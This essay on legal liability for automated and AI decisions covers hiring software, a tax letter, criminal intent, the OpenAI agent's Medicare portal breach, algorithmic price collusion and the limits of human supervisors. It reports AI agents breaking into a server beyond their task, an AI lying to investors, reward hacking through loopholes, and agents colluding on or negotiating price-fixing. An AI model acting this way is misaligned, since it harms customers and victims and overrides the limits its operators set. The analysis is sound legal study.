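Attribution normally makes an employer liable for the acts of its agent, a person or company that acts on its behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimant wants to use the same relationship to make the agent itself liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. He was turned down for all of them, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). He sued Workday instead of the employers, under three US discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents.

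The federal regulator, the EEOC (2024), supported him in a brief that offered three possible grounds for holding Workday liable, one of which was that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that ground. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Disparate impact claims avoid the difficulty that troubled the judges in Singapore, because nobody has to find discriminatory intent in the software or its programmers.

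The claim against the vendor was stronger the more its software did without direction from employers. On Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but recommending some candidates and rejecting others. If a hospital's recruiter tells a program to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the rule is the hospital's and the vendor has only supplied a tool. But if the recruiter lets the program decide who looks promising, the vendor has taken over part of the hiring.

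An obvious objection is that an agent is supposed to be under the control of whoever it acts for, and employers cannot inspect Workday's rules or watch them being applied. Chang answers that a right of control is enough even if nobody uses it, and that employers can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. But the customers of almost any online service can cancel it or change its settings, so this argument could make many ordinary suppliers agents too. Chang's other distinction, between vendors that take a real part in choosing candidates and those that only supply a database, does more to exclude ordinary suppliers.

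No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, or finally settled whether it was an agent. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants across the country to join the age claim, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin's March 2026 order attracted a lot of attention but changed little. Later that month Workday asked for permission to appeal early, arguing that part of the age claim rested on a kind of deference to regulators that the Supreme Court had ended in 2024.

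The law firm FMG reports that in June 2026 the court let disability claims go ahead on the theory that the software may rely on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims under California's discrimination law also survived. ASE, an employers' association, thinks this could make a Californian vendor liable for results at employers in other states, but that an appeal court might disagree. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* lists race, sex, age and disability claims as surviving.

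### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced and sent a letter that the official had not read. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by the end of January, and described that figure as including interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

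Two of the three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) ruled for the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle everything. But they held that a decision needs both an outward act and a conclusion that somebody has reached, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had meant only to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax itself. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

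Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the official was doing his normal job and whether outsiders would take the result to be a decision. If the official had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr wrote that the usual idea of a decision, in which a person thinks and then acts, may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) also notes his doubt that the majority's approach suits automated decisions.

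The table compares the four disputes.

| Dispute | What people did | Whether anyone knew of the act in advance | Whose act it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2C2's trades on Quoine's exchange | Wrote the programs and the fallback price beforehand | No | The traders', so the contracts stood |
| Moffatt's air fare | Put a chatbot on the airline's website | Not established | Air Canada's |
| Mobley's job applications | Employers handed screening to Workday's software | Often not, according to Mobley | Possibly Workday's, as the employers' agent |
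| Pintarich's tax letter | An official handled the case, chose a template and keyed in details | Yes, but not of what the letter said about interest | Nobody's, as far as cancelling the interest was concerned |

Pintarich's letter involved more human work at the time than any of the others, yet it is the only one that failed to count as the act it appeared to be. The kind of law involved explains the difference. Contracts and statements depend largely on what the other side can see, and disparate impact depends on results. Cancelling tax interest is a power that a statute gives to the Commissioner of Taxation, who can use it in a case like this only if satisfied of certain things, such as that special circumstances make it fair. Because the thinking is part of the power, the court had to ask whether anyone had used the power at all. In the other disputes, the act had plainly happened and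 the question was whose it was.

It is reasonable to want officials to think before they give up public money. But the majority's rule also let the tax office escape its own mistake by pointing to what had been in an official's mind, which Pintarich and his bank could not have known. B2C2's trading partners and Air Canada had no such escape. The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted this, and his view is more convincing because governments are automating more of their letters and decisions. Pintarich might have done better by arguing that he had a contract with the office, or that it could not go back on its word, but he raised both claims only on appeal, and all three judges agreed that this was too late.

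### Statutes that make the output official

Legislators can remove the need for an official to think about a decision by passing a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat one thing as another. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's. The Migration Act 1958 likewise treats some computer-made visa decisions as the minister's own. If the program was not working correctly, the minister can substitute a result more favourable to the applicant.

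With such a provision, an official decision can exist without any human involvement in the individual case, though people still have to choose the program and arrange for the agency to use it. The provision might not have helped Pintarich, because it would normally cover programs that an agency uses to make decisions, and the tax office used its template system only to write letters.

Only some Australian statutes contain these provisions. In 2023 a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated calculations to claim unlawful debts from people on welfare. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The government accepted this, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require many organisations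 to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people.

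## Offences and cartels that require a human state of mind

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental element, which is a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission explains that a court has to look for the mental element in a person, because nothing an AI system "knows" can count. A tribunal could treat a chatbot's words as Air Canada's without asking what anyone at the airline was thinking. But a court can convict someone of perjury only if that person knew or believed that the statement was false. A lack of human direction therefore protects defendants more in criminal law than in the civil claims described so far.

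A person who deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime, for example by ordering an agent to empty a stranger's bank account, is guilty, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty. Guilt is harder to assign when the user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime along the way. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines such an agent hiring people through online job sites, each for a small task that looks innocent. The user never wanted a crime, the workers don't know they are part of one, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind in law.

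Krook also discusses a real English case in which a chatbot's part in a crime had no legal consequences. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it replied "I'm impressed." When he doubted that he could reach the Queen, it told him he could. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. A person who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since the Court of Appeal suggested in 1997 that saying "oh goody" could be enough encouragement. Chail went to prison, but the judge did not consider whether Replika's maker was liable.

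Companies have no minds either, so courts usually attribute a person's state of mind to them. In England that person traditionally had to be someone at the top, such as a director, although since 2023 a senior manager has been enough for fraud and other economic crimes. American federal courts accept any employee who was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Even then, somebody must have had the guilty mind. Suppose an engineer knows that an AI sales agent is rewarded for signed contracts, and a manager knows that nobody reads its messages. Together they know enough to be worried, but English courts generally refuse to combine what two innocent people know, though some American courts have been willing to.

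### An AI that lies to investors

The Law Commission works through an example under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The section makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either intending to persuade someone to invest or being reckless about whether it might persuade them. In the example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that people sign more often when it misdescribes the company's products. It writes and sends the messages by itself, and no employee reads them.

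The requirement about persuading people to invest is easy to meet, because the company presumably wanted the system to persuade them. The Law Commission also assumes that the system's messages count as the company's statements. The remaining question is what anyone at the company knew about the messages being false.

Actual knowledge is hard to prove here. The staff knew that messages were going out, but they had not seen any particular message, let alone noticed that it was false. A prosecutor could argue that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided checking, which English courts can treat as knowledge. The prosecutor would need evidence of real suspicion, such as an email expressing concern, so this argument would not work against a manager who never thought about whether the messages were true.

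To be reckless, the company need only have been aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and have taken that risk unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks even this may be hard to prove, because the company might not have foreseen the risk, or might have thought it so unlikely that taking it seemed reasonable. Much would depend on how the company had trained and tested the system.

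That excuse is weaker than it was when the Law Commission published its paper in 2025. Reward hacking is now well known, and ASD (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, has warned the public that agents may achieve an objective through loopholes that conflict with what the user wanted. It described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. An investment firm that had read such a warning could hardly say that the general risk had never occurred to it. Its lawyers would have to argue that the risk was small or that the firm had taken sensible precautions.

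The law also gives the firm an incentive not to check its system's messages. Suppose an employee checks 200 messages before launch and finds three false ones. If the firm then sends 10,000 a month without changing anything, it should expect about 150 false statements a month, and the employee's report would be strong evidence of recklessness. A firm that never checked would have no such report. Its failure to check would be the claimant's best argument in a negligence claim, but could leave a prosecutor without proof of what anyone knew.

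### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 this problem arose in a real case in Australia. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

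The portal gives researchers and journalists totals for things like drug subsidies, so much of its data was already public. The agent also obtained data that was not public. OpenAI later told the government by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

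No one at OpenAI seems to have noticed for nearly two months. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days.

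Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach on 24 September and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". It published an apology five days later, admitting it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

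An apology for "actions we did not intend" is also close to a legal defence. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. Hattie would not say whether anyone had committed it, but called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention and knowledge of whoever deployed the agent, which Hattie expected to be very difficult when the agent had done something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

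Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Recklessness about whether it is authorised is not enough. OpenAI's staff knew about the breach by August, but to have committed the offence, they would have needed to know in June, and nothing in the published record suggests that anyone did.

Under an unusual rule in Australian law, a court can find that a company had the required fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, even if no director ordered it. A prosecutor might argue that running agents on the open internet with reduced safeguards, and not noticing for weeks what they had done, shows such a culture. But the Code normally starts from an act by an employee, agent or officer of the company, and an AI agent does not fit easily into any of these categories, even "agent", which was meant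 for people and companies.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks Australia should prosecute OpenAI anyway and hold its officers to account. He called the company's security "woeful" and said it could have prevented the breach simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. This is a good argument that OpenAI was careless, but even gross carelessness would not be enough for the offence Hattie named, which requires knowledge.

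The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, objects to talk of rogue agents. When telephone failures stopped Australians from reaching the emergency number, nobody blamed the computers. Quiggin argues that the fault in such cases lies with the person who wrote the prompt or the company that made the software, and that if nobody can tell which, each should be liable for the whole loss. That rule would help where a customer's request and a developer's model had combined to cause damage. At the Medicare portal, OpenAI both made the model and set the task, so no other party shared the blame.

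But Quiggin is writing about damages, which would be modest here. Albanese called the privacy effects minor, and a bill for some weeks of investigation would hardly change the behaviour of a company as large as OpenAI. This is why Walsh prefers criminal liability to fines.

OpenAI's awareness of the risk would matter more under an offence based on recklessness. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company had rated two newly disclosed cases "critical" and had found them only months after they happened. Such discoveries make later breaches easier to foresee, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff foresaw in June. Evidence from before June, such as published research on agents that break rules to finish a task, would be more useful to a prosecutor.

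On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by officials. It also said that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can seek large penalties, require incidents to be reported, and introduce legislation in 2027. Asked whether the planned laws would have covered the June incident, Albanese did not answer directly. As of early December 2026, nobody had been charged, and the law that made a charge unlikely had not changed.

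### Sellers that learn to charge more

The act at the Medicare portal could have been a crime if a person had done it knowingly. Pricing software raises a harder problem, because it can produce the effects of a cartel without anything the law recognises as an agreement.

The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, and most later work builds on it. Two simulated sellers offered similar products and chose prices at the same time in each round. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s, where s is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in each seller's table.

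After every round, the seller updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from that round, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the best estimate in the table for that new situation. As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which Calvano and colleagues set at 0.95. Suppose an entry is 6, α is 0.15, the profit is 0.3 and the best entry for the new situation is 6.4. The profit plus the discounted best entry is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.38, so the original entry rises to 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 6.38 = 6.057.

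The sellers also had to try prices that looked bad, so they sometimes picked a price at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price after t rounds was e^(−0.000004t), which is 67% after 100,000 rounds and under 2% after a million. The researchers instructed the sellers only to earn profit and gave them no way to communicate except through their prices.

In this market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and each seller earns 0.223 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the sellers ended up between these two points:

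Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. In the main experiment it averaged 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 a round, and it stayed between roughly 70% and 90% over a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still far from competitive.

High prices alone might mean that the sellers had learned badly. If both charge 1.92, either can earn about 22% more in that round by cutting its price to about 1.66. To check, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other usually cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level over the next several rounds. The retaliation generally made the original cut unprofitable. Human cartels keep their members in line in much the same way, but no one had programmed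 these sellers to retaliate.

### Whether this was really collusion

One objection is that the sellers learned far too slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need almost five years for 500,000 rounds, and most of the early prices would be close to random. Calvano and colleagues answer that a company could train its software in a simulation before using it.

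That answer creates a problem, because a company cannot easily train its software against a competitor's real software. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn paired algorithms that had learned to keep prices high with unfamiliar opponents. The high prices consistently broke down, apparently because each algorithm had learned to cooperate with one particular partner. Collusion survived better when the researchers limited the strategies the algorithms could use, so competitors who wanted it to last would have reason to coordinate the design of their software. Such coordination would leave evidence of human conduct, which ordinary cartel law can deal with.

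Other researchers suspect that the result comes from a weakness in the learning method. Basic Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price the seller charged, so its estimates for other prices can stay outdated for a long time. When John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes let their algorithms also work out what other prices would have earned in the same round, prices fell to near the competitive level. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that profits can look collusive because the algorithms have explored too little, not because they are sophisticated.

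Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If high prices come from poor exploration, better software may lower them without legal intervention, and companies will want it because it earns them more. If high prices come from learned retaliation, better software may raise them further.

### Petrol stations and language models

German petrol stations provide the main evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied how their margins changed after pricing software became widely available there around 2017. Adoption was not public, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby, but did not rise at adopting stations with no local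 competition. In local markets with only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did.

If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should also have gained. The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs learning to respond to each other. But the researchers could not inspect the software or prove which stations used it. Some competitors may also have bought from the same supplier, and a supplier's design could raise prices without any learning.

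Language models can settle on prices above the competitive level in hundreds of rounds rather than hundreds of thousands. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. The agents received the recent prices and profits and could write notes for use in later rounds. Their instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Some of the agents' notes stated the aim of avoiding a price war.

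GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a simulated market with two sellers is much simpler than a real one. But the objection about learning time no longer applies, because the models had learned about pricing and price wars from human text before the first round. Human direction also matters more, since a manager who types "maximise long-run profit" may, probably without realising it, be choosing higher prices than one who adds a sentence about winning customers.

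Agents that can send messages may go further and make an actual deal. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded competing vending-machine agents to fix their prices. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

### Why the law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still involves some contact between competitors. Charging the same high price as a competitor does not by itself violate either law. In 1993, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices up by watching each other, as "not in itself unlawful".

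Courts look for a meeting or a message between competitors for a practical reason. A petrol station owner can see the sign across the road and knows that cutting prices will lead the other station to cut them too. A court could hardly order the owner to forget this, and ordering the owner to charge a competitive price would turn judges into price regulators. Human cartels have usually needed a meeting or a message because it is hard to settle on a shared price by guesswork.

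When people agree to fix prices and software only carries out the agreement, existing law works well. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing with other sellers to coordinate their pricing algorithms. The prosecutors did not need to show that anyone had chosen each price, because the crime was the agreement.

Two Q-learning sellers make no such agreement. Their owners may never have spoken, and the programs share only public prices. Even if the owners learn from a report that their programs punish price cuts, and leave them running, they have still not agreed on anything.

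The Law Commission's example of two agents that secretly collude on price falls in between. If the agents exchange messages and agree on a price, a court could attribute the messages to the companies, as it might with an order for phone cases. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors similarly treat a pricing algorithm as remaining under the firm's control. EU fines require only negligence, so a company might be fined even if no manager knew about the deal. Sending a manager to prison under American law would be harder, because a criminal conviction for price-fixing requires intent.

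Most recent American cases involve competitors that use the same pricing software. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. They alleged that it used private lease information from landlords to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement that included no fine. It would stop using competitors' private data to calculate current recommendations, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. These terms limit the software's design and do not require a finding about what the landlords intended.

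Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that used pricing software from Cendyn. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. The court held that buying the same product from the same supplier was not in itself an unlawful restraint of trade.

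Two states have since changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods "used by two or more persons" that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy and pressuring another business to adopt the prices the method recommends. It also makes starting a case easier, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that combines information from several landlords, if they do so knowingly or with reckless disregard.

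New York's standard is closer to the investor example than to traditional cartel law, since a landlord can break it without contacting another landlord. But neither statute clearly covers two companies that each train their own software on public prices, because California requires a conspiracy or pressure and New York requires a common tool. California's ban on the autonomy defence applies only to civil claims and does not create an agreement where there was none.

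### Replacing the guilty mind

Australia's review recommended that officials explore an offence of failing to prevent harm. Bot Mutiny describes the proposal as one under which a developer could be guilty if its model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Britain already has offences of this type for bribery and, since September 2025, for fraud. Those require a person connected with the company, such as an employee, to commit the underlying crime, so an AI acting by itself would not trigger them. The Australian offence would avoid this limit because it would be based on what the model did.

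Strict liability would go further and make reasonable steps irrelevant too. In a 1972 English case, a paper-maker's tank overflowed into a river after leaves and brambles blocked its pumps. The House of Lords upheld the conviction although nobody had proved that the company knew about the overflow or had been careless. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks, and for users where a risk is common knowledge, but would keep the intent requirement for people who deliberately get around an AI's safeguards.

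A third approach keeps the familiar offences but judges the company by an objective standard. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and judge the conduct of their makers and users by what the law expects of reasonable people. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as a tendency to punish a competitor's price cut. A regulator could test for this tendency much as Calvano and colleagues did.

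| Remedy | What the authorities must prove | AI that lies to investors | Medicare portal | Separate pricing algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to prevent harm, in the Australian wording | Harmful conduct by a model, and no reasonable steps by its developer | Could reach the developer, but not a company that only used the model | Could reach OpenAI, depending on its precautions | Only if high prices count as "harmful conduct" |
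| Strict corporate offence | That the forbidden result happened | Reaches the company | Reaches OpenAI if the access was unauthorised | Only if legislators prohibit the result |
| Objective standard | That a reasonable company would have known or acted differently | Reaches a company that should have checked the messages | Reaches OpenAI if it should have restricted or watched the agent | Possible, by testing the algorithm |

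From 1981, English criminal law used an objective standard for recklessness, under which a defendant could be guilty of reckless damage without having noticed an obvious risk. The House of Lords abandoned the rule in 2003, in a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop. The fire destroyed more than they expected, and it seemed unjust to convict them for missing a risk that an adult would have seen. That objection is much weaker for a large company, which can hire people to look for risks and does not go to prison, but it still applies if the penalty falls on an individual engineer.

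Strict liability would also give companies less reason to search for their own breaches if every discovery meant a conviction, whatever precautions they had taken. The government learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found, although it reported late. The same review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting, along with protections for developers that disclose incidents, which suggests that officials saw the problem. An offence of failing to prevent harm would give companies more reason to search, since their searches and reports could count as reasonable steps. If legislators extended that offence from developers to companies that use AI, the investment firm that never reads its messages could no longer rely on having known nothing.

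Objective tests are harder to write for pricing. A shop that matches a competitor's price cut may be punishing the competitor or just competing. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed in 2024 that regulators look at whether a seller keeps passing up profit. In Calvano's market, a seller that stays at 1.92 next to a competitor at the same price forgoes a 22% increase in profit every round. A seller that didn't expect retaliation would have little reason to do that for long. The test needs only data on prices and demand, and it does not matter whether the price was set by a person, a table of 3,375 numbers or a language model. But a seller might also fail the test because its software is bad, and lawmakers who adopted the test would have to decide whether to punish that.

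## Human supervisors: whether they help and what the law makes of them

A company accused of failing to prevent harm will often point to someone it employed to check the system's work, and regulators ask for such supervisors too. But supervisors are a useful precaution only if they catch mistakes without adding too many of their own, and researchers have often found that they catch too few and add too many.

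### Whether a second look improves decisions

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the system working alone. It tended to beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person tended to lower the results when the system was better.

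A supervisor can catch most of a system's mistakes and still do harm. Suppose a system decides 100 cases and gets five wrong. Its supervisor corrects three of the five but also overrules four of the 95 correct decisions, so the number of mistakes rises from five to six.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and to discount information that contradicts it. Rejecting good automated advice is known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, people were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept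 incorrect advice.

Automation bias seems to be weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own field.

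But wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, for rating mammograms. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

A bad supervisor can also make a system less fair. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions.

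Supervisors help most when they know something the system does not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records.

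A system can also help by showing people where to look. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system rated the risk in each mammogram. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest, whereas normally two read every scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without significantly more false alarms.

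### Why attention runs out

People check less carefully when they check often and rarely find a problem. Coding agents ask users for permission, and users nearly always give it. Hospital computers similarly warn doctors about risky prescriptions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of the alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who has dismissed 30 pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit.

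Effort also affects whether people correct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the mistakes they believed an AI system had made when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. So if an employer makes it slower to reject the system's answer than to accept it, for example by requiring a written reason, staff will probably accept more answers, whether or not they are right.

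*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, acknowledges that the evidence on time pressure is less consistent. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts gave up a correct first estimate for a wrong AI suggestion about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Extra time does not reliably prevent errors either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who knew that an AI system was usually right became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, after researching the questions online.

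AI agents make the problem worse because they take so many small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 320 in an eight-hour day, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take her two hours and 40 minutes. She would probably still miss the gradual damage done by, say, a series of curt refusals to the same colleague.

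Baum and colleagues suggest that the supervisor do most of her work before and after the agent does its own. Beforehand, she would write down the rules and values it must follow and the situations in which it must stop and ask. Afterward, she would inspect its records and revise the rules. They take this partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. Monitoring is the hardest of these tasks to keep up for long.

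This is sensible, but rules written in advance cover only what their author thought of. The operator of crabby-rathbun had also written standing instructions, but none required the agent to ask before attacking anyone. Baum and colleagues think that whoever sets the rules owes others an explanation for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions.

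To do the job well, supervisors need enough time for each case, and few enough cases that they don't miss a real problem among hundreds of harmless ones. They need information that did not come from the system itself, such as the caller's voice in Allegheny County, and they must be competent to form their own view before seeing the system's. They also need the power to stop the system without losing pay or having to justify each interruption to a hostile manager.

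### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a supervisor who lacks these things can be blamed for an accident despite having had little control over it. She compares the human nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When that human absorbs the blame, the technology and the company behind it are protected.

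One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but its light in the control room went out anyway, because the light responded to the signal to close and not to the valve's position. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had relied on the light.

#### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second to reduce false alarms,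 and had turned off the manufacturer's own braking system while Uber's computer was driving.

Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked up only about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

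A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

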